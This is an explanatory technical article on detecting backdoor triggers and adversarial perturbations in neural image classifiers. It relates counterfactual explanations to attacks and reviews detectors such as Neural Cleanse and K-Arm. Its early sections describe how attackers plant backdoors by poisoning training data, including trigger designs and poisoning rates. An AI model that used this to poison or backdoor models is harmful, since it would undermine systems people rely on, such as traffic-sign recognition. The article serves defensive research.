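# Detecting Backdoor and Adversarial Triggers in Neural Classifiers with Explanations and Input Perturbations

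## What are backdoors, adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Most are now neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers (weights) that training adjusts using labelled examples. An attacker can make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing the picture slightly. In some cases, the attacker has first tampered with the training to give the model a backdoor, or Trojan. This is hidden behaviour that produces the attacker's chosen output when a certain pattern, the trigger, is present, while the model acts normally otherwise. An attacker who never touched the training can still compute a harmful change to the picture afterwards, called an adversarial perturbation. In both cases, two nearly identical pictures get different labels, and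 the difference between them is a clue to the attack. Counterfactual explanations use the same kind of comparison to tell people why a computer made a decision, such as turning down their loan application.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier computes a list of numbers f(x) from an input x, one for each class, and outputs the class with the largest number. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) write this as F(x) = arg max f(x) in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. The numbers are usually probabilities, because the last step of the network turns raw scores into positive values that add up to 1. If a photograph gets 0.90 for "stop sign", 0.07 for "speed limit" and 0.03 for "warning", the classifier labels it "stop sign". Before the last step, the photograph passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs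 by its weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The units in each layer are called neurons, and their outputs are called activations.

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which their scores tie for first place. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of about 150,000 dimensions, so the nearest boundary could lie in a great many directions. The gradient with respect to the input helps narrow the search by giving, for every pixel, how fast a chosen class's score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the weights, which stay fixed here while the picture changes. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoor detection, point out that image networks are differentiable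 all the way back to the pixels, whereas language models take in discrete tokens. This differentiability helped people search for triggers as much as it helped people compute attacks on images.

### How data poisoning plants a backdoor

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a user who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and checks only its accuracy on held-out images. The attacker poisons the training data by stamping a small pattern on copies of a random share of the training images, giving the copies the label the attacker wants, and adding them to the training set. The attacker then trains the network as usual, without changing its architecture.

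They first tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. They ran the attack for all 90 ordered pairs of digits, for example making the network classify a 1 with the trigger as a 5. On clean digits, the error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor. On digits with the trigger, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

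The second experiment used US traffic signs and triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. All three networks classified more than 90% of the stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer who checked each class separately might have noticed.

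The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When a user adapted a poisoned US network to Swedish signs, the new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. This drop came from groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the picture for local features) that were active only when the trigger was present.

The share of training images an attacker must poison varies widely. Gu and colleagues reported a successful attack on digit recognition with 10% of the training set poisoned. According to Guo and colleagues, a later attack on face recognition by Chen and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time with about one image in 10,000 poisoned. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained over 11,000 backdoored models to compare such settings and found that trigger size mattered more than the share of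 poisoned images. Anyone who looks through the training set can spot poisoned images that have the wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker therefore alters only images that already belong to the target class, the class the attacker wants as output, and leaves their labels correct. This usually takes more poisoned images.

### What a trigger can look like

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) sorts triggers into patches, blended or frequency-based patterns, natural features, transformations, and triggers that differ from one image to the next.

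- A patch replaces the pixels in one small region. With a mask m that is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern v, the altered picture is m·v + (1 − m)·x.
- A blended pattern mixes with the picture instead of covering it, so that each affected pixel becomes λ·v + (1 − λ)·x. Chen and co-workers blended in a pair of black-framed glasses, in one illustration with λ = 0.2.
- A warp or filter changes the picture as a whole, for instance by bending it very slightly, as if the viewpoint had moved, or by giving it a sepia tone.
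- An input-specific pattern is different for every picture: in one attack a second network hides a short string of the attacker's choice in each image as faint noise.
- A natural feature needs no editing at all. The attacker relabels training photographs that happen to contain, say, a red car, and any later photograph with a red car then activates the backdoor.

Some triggers make the network assign every picture to the target class. Others work only on pictures whose true class is one particular class, called the source class. To make the second kind, the attacker also adds the trigger to training images from other classes but leaves their labels correct, so that the network learns to ignore the trigger on those images.

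### Adversarial examples

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a test input modified so that a deployed model misclassifies it. The attacker typically looks for the smallest change δ to an input x that makes the model's output F(x + δ) the target class, or any wrong class. An attacker with access to the model's weights can use the gradient to choose the direction of the change. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step along the gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many steps, and after each one it brings the picture back to within an allowed distance of the original. Attackers who can only submit pictures and read the model's answers can also find adversarial examples, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries in more recent methods.

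A universal perturbation is one fixed change that causes misclassification on many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers found such changes by optimising over a sample of images, and the changes also worked on networks with other designs. An adversarial patch is a visible change confined to one region of the image. The attacker can alter the pixels in that region by any amount, which makes it practical to print the patch and use it in the physical world. Vassilev and colleagues cite black and white stickers that fooled a road-sign classifier, and printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or impersonate someone else.

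Unlike a backdoor, an adversarial example requires no change to the model, and the attacker acts only after training. A backdoor attacker must interfere with training and later present the trigger, but can choose what the trigger is, such as a Post-it note. A sticker meant to fool a network without a backdoor must carry whatever pattern the optimisation finds. Gu and colleagues think of adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models".

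Backdoors and adversarial examples can be hard to tell apart from a classifier's behavior alone. Reese and colleagues note that if a patch on a picture reliably causes a wrong label, the cause could be either. Some attacks combine both. Zhong and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on one model and then used it as the trigger for a backdoor in another. In their tests on German traffic signs, poisoning between 1.7% and 4.7% of the training images gave a success rate of around 90%.

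### Counterfactual explanations and attribution maps

A counterfactual explanation states which input values led a model to return score p, and which other values would have led it to return p′ with everything else the same. Ideally, the values change as little as possible, which gives what philosophers call the closest possible world. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant can understand this explanation without learning the bank's formula.

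A counterfactual for a picture is a second picture, close to the first, that the classifier labels differently. The network labels the stop sign with the yellow Post-it "speed limit", but labels the same photograph without the Post-it "stop sign", so the difference between the two pictures is the trigger. Finding a counterfactual has the same mathematical form as finding an adversarial example, and both require a definition of "close". Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of distance open and often prefer several varied counterfactuals to a single closest one. The choice matters when looking for triggers, because a search that minimizes the number of changed pixels favours small patches, while one that minimizes the sum of the squared changes favours faint changes across the whole picture.

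An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each part of an input (or each neuron) a score for how much it contributed to a decision. Abad and colleagues describe the common methods. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of one class's score with respect to the outputs of a convolutional layer and turns it into a rough heat map of the regions that matter for that class. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on similar inputs. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. On the stop sign with the Post-it, a faithful map for "speed limit" would be brightest over the Post-it, but it would not show what label the picture would get without the Post-it, because finding that out requires changing the picture and running the classifier again.

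### What a defender has to work with

Which of these tools a defender can use depends first on their access to the model. Guo and colleagues call a defence white-box if the defender can read the weights and activations, and black-box if the defender can see only inputs and outputs. Some black-box services return a probability for every class, while others return only the predicted label. Without the weights, a defender cannot compute gradients directly but can estimate them from many queries.

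Whether a defender has clean data also matters. Some have a small set of images they trust, and others have none. Those who bought or downloaded a trained model usually cannot see its training data, so they cannot check it for poisoned images, which would be the most direct defence.

Model-level detection checks whether a model contains a backdoor. It runs once, before anyone relies on the model, so the computation can be long, but the defender has no example of the trigger and must search for one. Input-level detection checks whether a single input carries a trigger. Any trigger is already present in the input being examined, but the check must run on every input, and in a self-driving car it must be fast.

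### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues compute it on pictures from all the other classes. Excluding the target class makes sense because, with ten classes of equal size, including it would give even a sticker with no effect a success rate of about 10%. Researchers report the success rate together with accuracy on clean pictures, because an attack that greatly lowers that accuracy is easy to notice.

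A detector's true positive rate is the share of bad cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags by mistake. Suppose a detector examines 100 backdoored and 100 clean models and flags 80 of the backdoored models and 10 of the clean ones. Its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%. But if only one in 100 downloaded models has a backdoor, then among 10,000 downloads the detector flags 80 of the 100 backdoored models and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about 93% of its alarms are false.

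Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen cut-off. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A cut-off of 0.65 catches two of the three backdoored models with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but also raises one false alarm. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random clean one. In the example, the backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

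TrojAI switched its main measure from cross-entropy to AUC because cross-entropy heavily penalised confident mistakes, and teams were spending their time adjusting probabilities. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every clean model 0.8 and every backdoored model 0.9 has an AUC of 1.0, but it would flag every model at a cut-off of 0.5.

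## Why would a small change that flips a decision expose a trigger?

In a backdoored network, adding the trigger is a small change that moves almost any input into one class, however little the input resembles that class. In a clean network, flipping a prediction from "stop sign" to "speed limit" should normally take a larger change. A search for the smallest change that flips the label is therefore likely to find the trigger or something close to it. But clean image classifiers also have adversarial examples, so a small change that flips the label doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

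### One search with two uses

For an input x, the search looks for the x′ that minimises d(x, x′) subject to F(x′) ≠ F(x), where d measures distance. A targeted search requires F(x′) to be one particular class. Someone looking for a trigger cares about the difference, δ = x′ − x. *Weak Robust Compatibility Between Learning Algorithms and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Algorithms* (2024) defines the counterfactual explanation as this difference and treats the distance as a measure of the explanation's strength.

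The label jumps from one class to another, so it has no useful gradient. Wachter and colleagues therefore work with the model's score f and minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the score they want. They repeat the minimisation with larger values of λ, which give more weight to reaching y′, until the solution is good enough. Because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, they run it from several random starting points. The different end points can serve as explanations of one decision or, in a search for triggers, as candidates.

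The choice of distance function d strongly affects which counterfactual the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With squared Euclidean distance, and race restricted to its two permitted values, 0 and 1, the nearest counterfactual had a grade-point average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they scaled each change by how much that feature varies between students, the nearest counterfactual had a grade-point average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. Without the restriction on race, the search had given this student a race value of 0.3.

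One suggested measure for explanations adds up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's typical variation, because minimizing this sum tends to leave most features unchanged. Attackers usually prefer small, hard-to-see changes to many pixels.

Many counterfactual methods also require x′ to look like real data. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) note that ordinary gradient search on images tends to produce adversarial examples, so they search along a low-dimensional manifold, roughly the set of images a generative model can produce. This restriction makes sense for explaining a decision but could be a mistake when looking for triggers. A stop sign with a yellow square on it may well lie outside that set, and the search would then never reach it.

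### Are counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same thing?

Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but they think the standard attacks use the wrong distance functions. They also think adversarial images tend to lie slightly outside the space of real images and so don't describe a possible world.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reservations. A sparse change can still explain nothing, since Su and co-workers fooled networks on most of their test images by changing a single pixel. Adversarial pictures can also exist in the real world, where they have still fooled a network after people printed them and photographed them with poor cameras. Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in what the inputs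 mean. People understand income, so "Your income was too low" is an explanation, but the redness of one pixel doesn't help them understand why a network classified a picture as a building.

In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) argues that the two are not equivalent. Even if an image classifier were always right, a search starting from a picture of a 3 could find a similar-looking 9. That 9 would be a counterfactual, but not an adversarial example, because the classifier would label it correctly. On this view, an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. In one of Freiesleben's examples, a bank would have granted an applicant a loan if they had earned €5,000 more and had one fewer loan. If the applicant could also have got the loan by claiming to own two more pets, that would be an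 attack.

Freiesleben's other, less important distinction is that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different label, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough to be useful. A looser search can include changes that are irrelevant to the decision. For example, an explanation might show an applicant a change in both gender and income when income alone made the difference. Similarly, a loose search for a trigger can return many irrelevant pixels along with the trigger.

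Researchers still disagree about when a counterfactual counts as an adversarial example. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) explicitly departs from Freiesleben's criterion and counts a counterfactual as adversarial if the change is small enough. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) instead bases the distinction on whether a person can see and understand the change, and whether the result is realistic.

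Misclassification seems the most useful of these criteria for finding triggers. A stop sign with a Post-it on it is still a stop sign, so the label "speed limit" is wrong, whereas a change that turned it into a real speed-limit sign would not be a trigger. But applying the criterion requires knowing the true label, and it does not distinguish planted triggers from adversarial noise. The Post-it is a partial exception to Browne and Swift's point about pixels, since the change consists only of pixels and anyone can see what it is.

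Freiesleben also explains why searches on images so often end in a misclassified picture. There are few classes, and the training pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, with different classes far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore probably unlike anything the network saw in training, and the network's answers are unreliable on such inputs. A backdoored network has these weak spots in addition to the one the attacker planted.

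### How far apart can the two answers be?

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared Wachter and colleagues' method with two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the attack by Carlini and Wagner. They assumed a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, which can also stand in for a network close to a given input. Let s be the desired score and m = s − f(x) the shortfall. With squared Euclidean distance, the methods change the input by:

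- m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²) for the counterfactual, where λ is now the weight on distance;
- c·w for Carlini and Wagner's attack, where c is the weight on changing the label;
- −f(x)·w / ‖w‖² for DeepFool.

All three changes lie along w and differ only in length. As λ shrinks to zero, the counterfactual change becomes m·w / ‖w‖², the shortest step that reaches the score s. This equals the Carlini and Wagner change if c = m / ‖w‖², and the DeepFool change if s = 0, which is the decision boundary. (Pawelczyk and colleagues give a particular non-zero λ for which the methods agree, but they dropped a factor of 1/λ on the way to it.)

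For other settings, they prove that the distance between the counterfactual and Carlini and Wagner's adversarial example is at most

‖(m/λ)(I − wwᵀ / (λ + ‖w‖²)) − cI‖ · ‖w‖,

where I is the identity matrix. For DeepFool, −f(x) / ‖w‖² takes the place of c. When the score is exactly linear the gap is simply |m / (λ + ‖w‖²) − c| · ‖w‖. The bounds tend to be tighter for inputs near the decision boundary and for models with small gradients.

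They also compared a counterfactual method and an attack that both search through the compressed representation inside a generative model. If the two methods share that model and may change every feature, they solve the same problem. Their answers are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart, where r₁ and r₂ are the search radii at which the methods succeeded and L is an upper bound on the factor by which the generative model can stretch distances.

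Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on data about income, bail and credit, and every measured distance was within its bound. They also ranked the features by how much each method changed them. For a neural network on the bail data, the counterfactual method's rank correlations with the two gradient attacks were 0.93 and 0.97. The two methods based on a generative model had a correlation of 1.00 with each other, but their correlations with the other three methods were only 0.65 to 0.71. The way a method searched therefore affected the rankings much more than whether it was designed as an explanation or an attack.

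The data were tables with named columns, not images. The bounds also assume that the score is close to linear around x, and a backdoor can break that assumption. If a network reacts only once most of the trigger is present, the gradient at a clean image may not point towards the trigger.

### Adding a trigger or removing one

A defender can run the comparison in two directions. They can start with a clean input and change it until the classifier assigns it to the suspected target class, which suits model-level detection. Or they can start with a positive input, one that the classifier already assigns to that class, and remove or alter parts until the label changes, which suits input-level detection. If the first input was clean, or the second carried a trigger, the difference between the original and changed versions is the candidate trigger.

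Earlier work on explanations has changed classifiers' decisions by both removing and adding parts of an input. Martens and Provost, whom Wachter and colleagues discuss, looked for words to remove from a web page so that a classifier would stop labelling it "adult". *ATEX-CF* (2026) both adds and deletes edges in graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges, and it chooses the additions using a method taken from an attack. *DMGNN* (2024) looks for backdoor triggers in graph classifiers by generating a graph close to the original that receives a different label. One part of its objective rewards the changed label, and another keeps the new graph realistic, on the assumption that the trigger is realistic too.

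### A worked example

Suppose a model assigns an input to the target class whenever a score g is above zero. In the clean model, g = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. In the backdoored model, g = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 + 5x₃, where x₃ can't be negative and is 0 in all clean data, like the corner that is dark in the digit images Gu and colleagues used. The two models give identical answers on clean data, so accuracy on that data can't distinguish them. The table shows the smallest change, measured as the sum of the absolute changes, that brings each of three inputs to the boundary at g = 0; crossing it takes slightly more.

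| Input (x₁, x₂), with x₃ = 0 | g | Change in the clean model | Change in the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3) | −1.1 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| (0.4, 0.5) | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| (0.2, 0) | −1.3 | 1.3 | 0.26 |

In the clean model, the change that flips a decision can alter x₁, x₂ or both. In the backdoored model, it always alters x₃, where each unit of change has five times the effect. Raising x₃ by just over 0.26 moves all three inputs into the target class.

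Raising x₁ by just over 1.3 in the clean model also moves all three inputs, so a shared change alone is not a sign of a backdoor. Every linear model has such a direction, because its score rises the same way everywhere. The two models differ in the size of the change, which is five times smaller in the backdoored one.

The result also depends on the choice of distance. With squared Euclidean distance, the formula from Pawelczyk and colleagues changes the first input by about (0.04, 0.04, 0.20). Most of the change is still in x₃, but some is now in the ordinary features.

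In the other direction, the search starts with a triggered input and looks for the smallest change that takes it out of the target class. If the attacker's trigger is x₃ = 1, adding it to the first input gives g = 3.9, and the smallest such change lowers x₃ by about 0.78. Both directions find the right feature, but neither recovers the trigger's full strength, because the search stops as soon as the label flips. For a clean positive input such as (0.9, 0.9), x₃ is already at its minimum, so the search has to lower x₁ or x₂, which are real features of the class, by 0.3 in total.

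A number like 0.22 means little without a comparison, such as with the changes needed to reach the other classes. The detector Neural Cleanse makes this comparison. Even then, an equally small change would flip the decision of a clean model that gave a weight of 5 to a genuine feature.

### What happens when someone attacks a backdoored network?

If a backdoor is a short cut, an ordinary adversarial attack should tend to find it, even when the person running the attack doesn't know it is there. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Their attack was untargeted, meaning that it maximised the network's error within a size limit without aiming for a particular wrong class. On a clean network, 10,000 adversarial examples spread about evenly over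 the classes, which would put roughly 11% in each of the nine wrong ones. On networks with a backdoor triggered by slight warping, at least 40% landed in the backdoor's target class, whichever of the ten classes that was.

Mu and colleagues saw the same drift with other triggers, on traffic signs, and with backdoors that shift each class to the next one instead of sending everything to a single class. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extends the work and also reports the drift on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

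Adversarial examples also resembled images with the trigger more closely in their internal features when they came from a backdoored network instead of a clean one. Mu and colleagues measured the distance between these features in the output of the last convolutional layer. From the clean network to the backdoored one, the distance fell from 48.13 to 15.85 with the warping trigger, from 135.91 to 78.18 with a faint striped pattern, and from 124.22 to 75.09 with a blended image. The researchers suspect that the backdoor creates neurons that respond to the trigger, and that the adversarial attack finds and activates them.

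They support this with a theorem about linear classifiers, which gives a lower bound on how much of the adversarial perturbation r lies along the trigger P. The theorem is too weak to support their conclusion that r is "very similar" to P. However many poisoned images there are and however strong the trigger is, the bound never exceeds about 0.38 of the perturbation's length, which allows an angle of up to 67.5 degrees between the two. That is still far more than chance, since a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture would typically have about 0.02 of its length along the trigger.

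A repair experiment by Mu and colleagues adds some evidence. They retrained backdoored networks on the networks' own adversarial examples with the correct labels, and then on clean images. If those adversarial examples resemble pictures with the trigger, this should teach the network to ignore the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the warping attack fell from 99.5% to 0.46%, compared with 12.8% after ordinary retraining on clean images. This evidence is not conclusive, because training on adversarial examples might weaken a backdoor for other reasons.

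This would need more work to serve as a detector. Mu and colleagues chose the perturbation size separately for each backdoor attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. They also set out to repair networks they knew had backdoors, so they had no need to measure how often a clean network's predictions similarly concentrate in one class.

### Three readings of the same difference

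When a small change flips a label, the difference could be a planted trigger or part of one. It could also be adversarial noise, which exploits a weakness the network acquired in ordinary training, or a real feature of the class, such as the line at the lower left that turns a 5 into a 6.

Some further checks help, but none is conclusive. If a person still sees the original class in the altered picture, the change is probably not a real feature of the new class, though it could be either a backdoor trigger or an adversarial perturbation. If the same change flips the decision on many pictures, it is not noise fitted to one of them, but it could still be a universal perturbation. If one class can be reached with an unusually small change compared with the others, that suggests a backdoor, though some classes may be easy to reach without one.

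Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no test can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the network towards "cat". The hat is a planted trigger, but the training set looks like one in which some cats wear hats. A tennis ball can also work as a trigger in an ordinary ImageNet classifier, even though nobody planted it.

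They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much the network's output on examples with that feature changes when one more training example contains it. If some other feature were stronger, they reason, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's. Measuring strength requires the training data, so a defender who has only the finished model must instead assume something about the trigger itself, for instance that it is small. An attacker who knows this can choose a trigger that doesn't fit the assumption.

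## How is a hidden patch reconstructed from a trained classifier?

Most methods for reconstructing a hidden patch build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). The method needs only the trained network and some clean, correctly labeled pictures. For each class in turn, Wang and colleagues search for the smallest patch that makes the network assign nearly all the pictures to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, they take that class to be the backdoor's target and its patch to be a reconstruction of the trigger.

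The attacker's trigger sends pictures from every other class to the target class, so the smallest patch that does this can't be larger than the trigger. The method assumes that the trigger works on pictures from all classes and is small compared with the patches needed to send pictures to the other classes.

### Searching for a mask and a pattern

As with any patch trigger, a mask m and a pattern p change each picture x to

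x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p.

A mask of zeros and ones is enough to describe a real sticker, but allowing values in between lets the search use gradients. The search fits a single m and p to all the pictures, whereas a counterfactual explanation is fitted to one picture.

For a suspected target class t, Wang and colleagues choose m and p to minimise, over the clean pictures,

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|.

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives class t a low probability. In the second term, |m| is the sum of the values in the mask, so an opaque patch of 4 by 4 pixels has size 16.

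The weight λ balances the two terms. If it is too low, the patch works but covers more of the picture than it needs to, and if it is too high, the mask shrinks until the patch stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the final patch sends more than 99% of the pictures to class t. The mask sizes are then comparable because the patches all have roughly the same success rate. They found that the exact percentage made little difference to detection.

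### Which mask is abnormally small?

Suppose a network has ten classes and the search gives masks of size 12, 58, 61, 64, 66, 69, 71, 74, 78 and 83. The median size is 67.5, and the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 6.5. Multiplying this deviation by 1.4826 gives 9.64, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes followed a normal distribution. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 9.64. The first class scores 55.5/9.64, or 5.8, and the last scores 15.5/9.64, or 1.6.

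Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. In this example, the cutoff is a mask size of about 48, so they would flag only the first class. They use medians because an outlier barely affects them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the first class would score only 2.6, because its small mask raises the standard deviation to almost 20.

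How well the test works depends on the number of classes. With two classes, both masks are equally far from the median, so each scores 0.67 whatever their sizes, and the test can never flag either class. With many classes, false alarms become likely. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be about 29 of the 1,283 people in one of the face-recognition networks that Wang and colleagues tested. They wrongly flagged 23 people in the backdoored version of that network but none in the clean version, so the mask sizes in the clean version can't have followed a normal distribution closely.

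### How close were the reconstructions?

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They made four by poisoning 10% to 20% of the training pictures with a white square in the bottom right corner. The other two came from Liu and colleagues, whose attack designs the trigger to excite particular neurons as strongly as possible. All six had a class with an anomaly index above 3, while the matching clean networks all stayed below 2. Apart from the 23 people, the only class wrongly flagged in a backdoored network was one person in the network with Liu and colleagues' square trigger.

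| Network | Classes | Size of true trigger | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, Liu and co-workers' square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, Liu and co-workers' watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the recovered patch was in the same corner as the true trigger and looked roughly like it, though some pixels were missing and others had the wrong colour. The penalty on size removes pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor, and the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour. In the last two networks, the recovered patch looked different and was elsewhere in the picture. All six patches, including these two, activated the backdoor more than 97.5%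 of the time.

A poor match between the recovered patch and the true trigger can matter when someone uses the patch to repair the network. Wang and colleagues switched off the neurons that responded most to the recovered patch. In the traffic-sign network, removing 30% of the neurons in one layer stopped both the recovered patch and the true trigger. In the network with Liu and co-workers' square trigger, the same treatment cut the recovered patch's success rate to 10.1% but left the true trigger's at 87.3%. Retraining on correctly labeled pictures that carried the recovered patch worked better, cutting the true trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

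Neural Cleanse did much worse in later tests than its results on the six original networks suggested it would. TrojAI, the government programme, supplied hundreds of image classifiers per round, about half of them backdoored, with varied designs and triggers such as coloured polygons. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, measured an AUC of 0.73 for Neural Cleanse in the first round. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, reported 0.50 for the same round, which is no better than guessing, and between 0.58 and 0.63 for the next three rounds. The gap between the two first-round figures suggests that the result depends heavily on the set-up.

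### One source class at a time

A patch search that uses pictures from every class can miss a backdoor that works on only one source class. Wang and colleagues suggested running the search separately for each pair of source and target classes, and found such a backdoor in a digit classifier.

In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) base their detector on pairs of a source class s and a target class t. For each pair, they look for the smallest change v that, when added to the pictures of class s, causes at least a set share of them, for instance 80%, to be classified as t. They use no mask because they are mainly looking for changes too faint to see, which may cover the whole picture. The search starts at v = 0 and follows the gradient of the average probability of t, stopping as soon as enough pictures are classified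 as t.

Their outlier test allows for the number of comparisons. A network with ten classes has 90 ordered pairs, and a backdoor with a single target class can involve at most nine of them. Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal r of each change's size, so that suspicious pairs have large values, and set aside the nine largest. They fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the other 81, taking into account that these are the lowest 81 and not a random sample. If G(r) is the fitted probability that a clean pair's value is at most r, the chance that the largest of K(K − 1) clean values reaches the observed maximum is

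1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1)),

where K is the number of classes. They raise an alarm if this is below a cut-off such as 0.05. Suppose the most suspicious pair has a value that only one clean pair in 1,000 would exceed. With 90 pairs, the formula gives 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or about 0.086, so there is no alarm. The formula treats the pairs as independent, which is doubtful when nine of them share each target class.

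If a network already confuses two classes, a small change is enough to push many pictures from one into the other. To correct for this, Xiang and colleagues record how the share of misclassified pictures grows with the size of the change, extend that curve back to zero misclassification, and add the extra distance to the pair's score.

### Choosing which class to search

Searching every class is slow, and searching every pair is much slower. For the face network with 1,283 people, Wang and colleagues needed about 14.6 seconds per person, a total of 5.2 hours. They cut this to 1.3 hours, and still found the target, by stopping all the searches early and finishing only those for the 100 people with the smallest masks, plus a random sample for comparison. But when Shen and colleagues tried the same kind of early selection on the first four TrojAI rounds, it classified only about 58% of the models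 correctly, because the true target class often had a large mask at first.

Their method, K-Arm, keeps the choice open. It borrows from the problem of a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide their time between trying new machines and playing the one that has paid best. Each possible target class and each source-target pair is an "arm", which makes N² arms for N classes, or 529 for a network with 23 classes. After two rounds of optimisation on every arm, the scheduler picks one arm at a time. It picks at random 30% of the time and otherwise takes the arm with the highest value of

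(first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + β / current mask size.

The first term favours masks that have been shrinking quickly, and the second, with β set to 100,000, favours masks that are already small. (The paper prints the two sizes in the first term in reverse order, which would favour masks that fail to shrink.) A class whose mask is large at first can therefore still end up with the smallest one. In one TrojAI model, the target class's mask was still larger than many others in the fifth round but later became the smallest.

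Two additions make the method faster and more accurate. Poisoning tends to raise the target class's score even on clean pictures, so K-Arm first drops classes that rarely have high scores. On networks with 1,000 classes, this left about 20 to search. K-Arm also repeats the search for each promising pair of classes in the opposite direction. If a small patch turns class A into class B and an equally small one turns B into A, the two classes probably just look alike. In TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, this check raised the AUC from 0.76–0.80 to 0.89–0.91. Ex-Ray, a later method, makes a similar comparison using the network's internal features.

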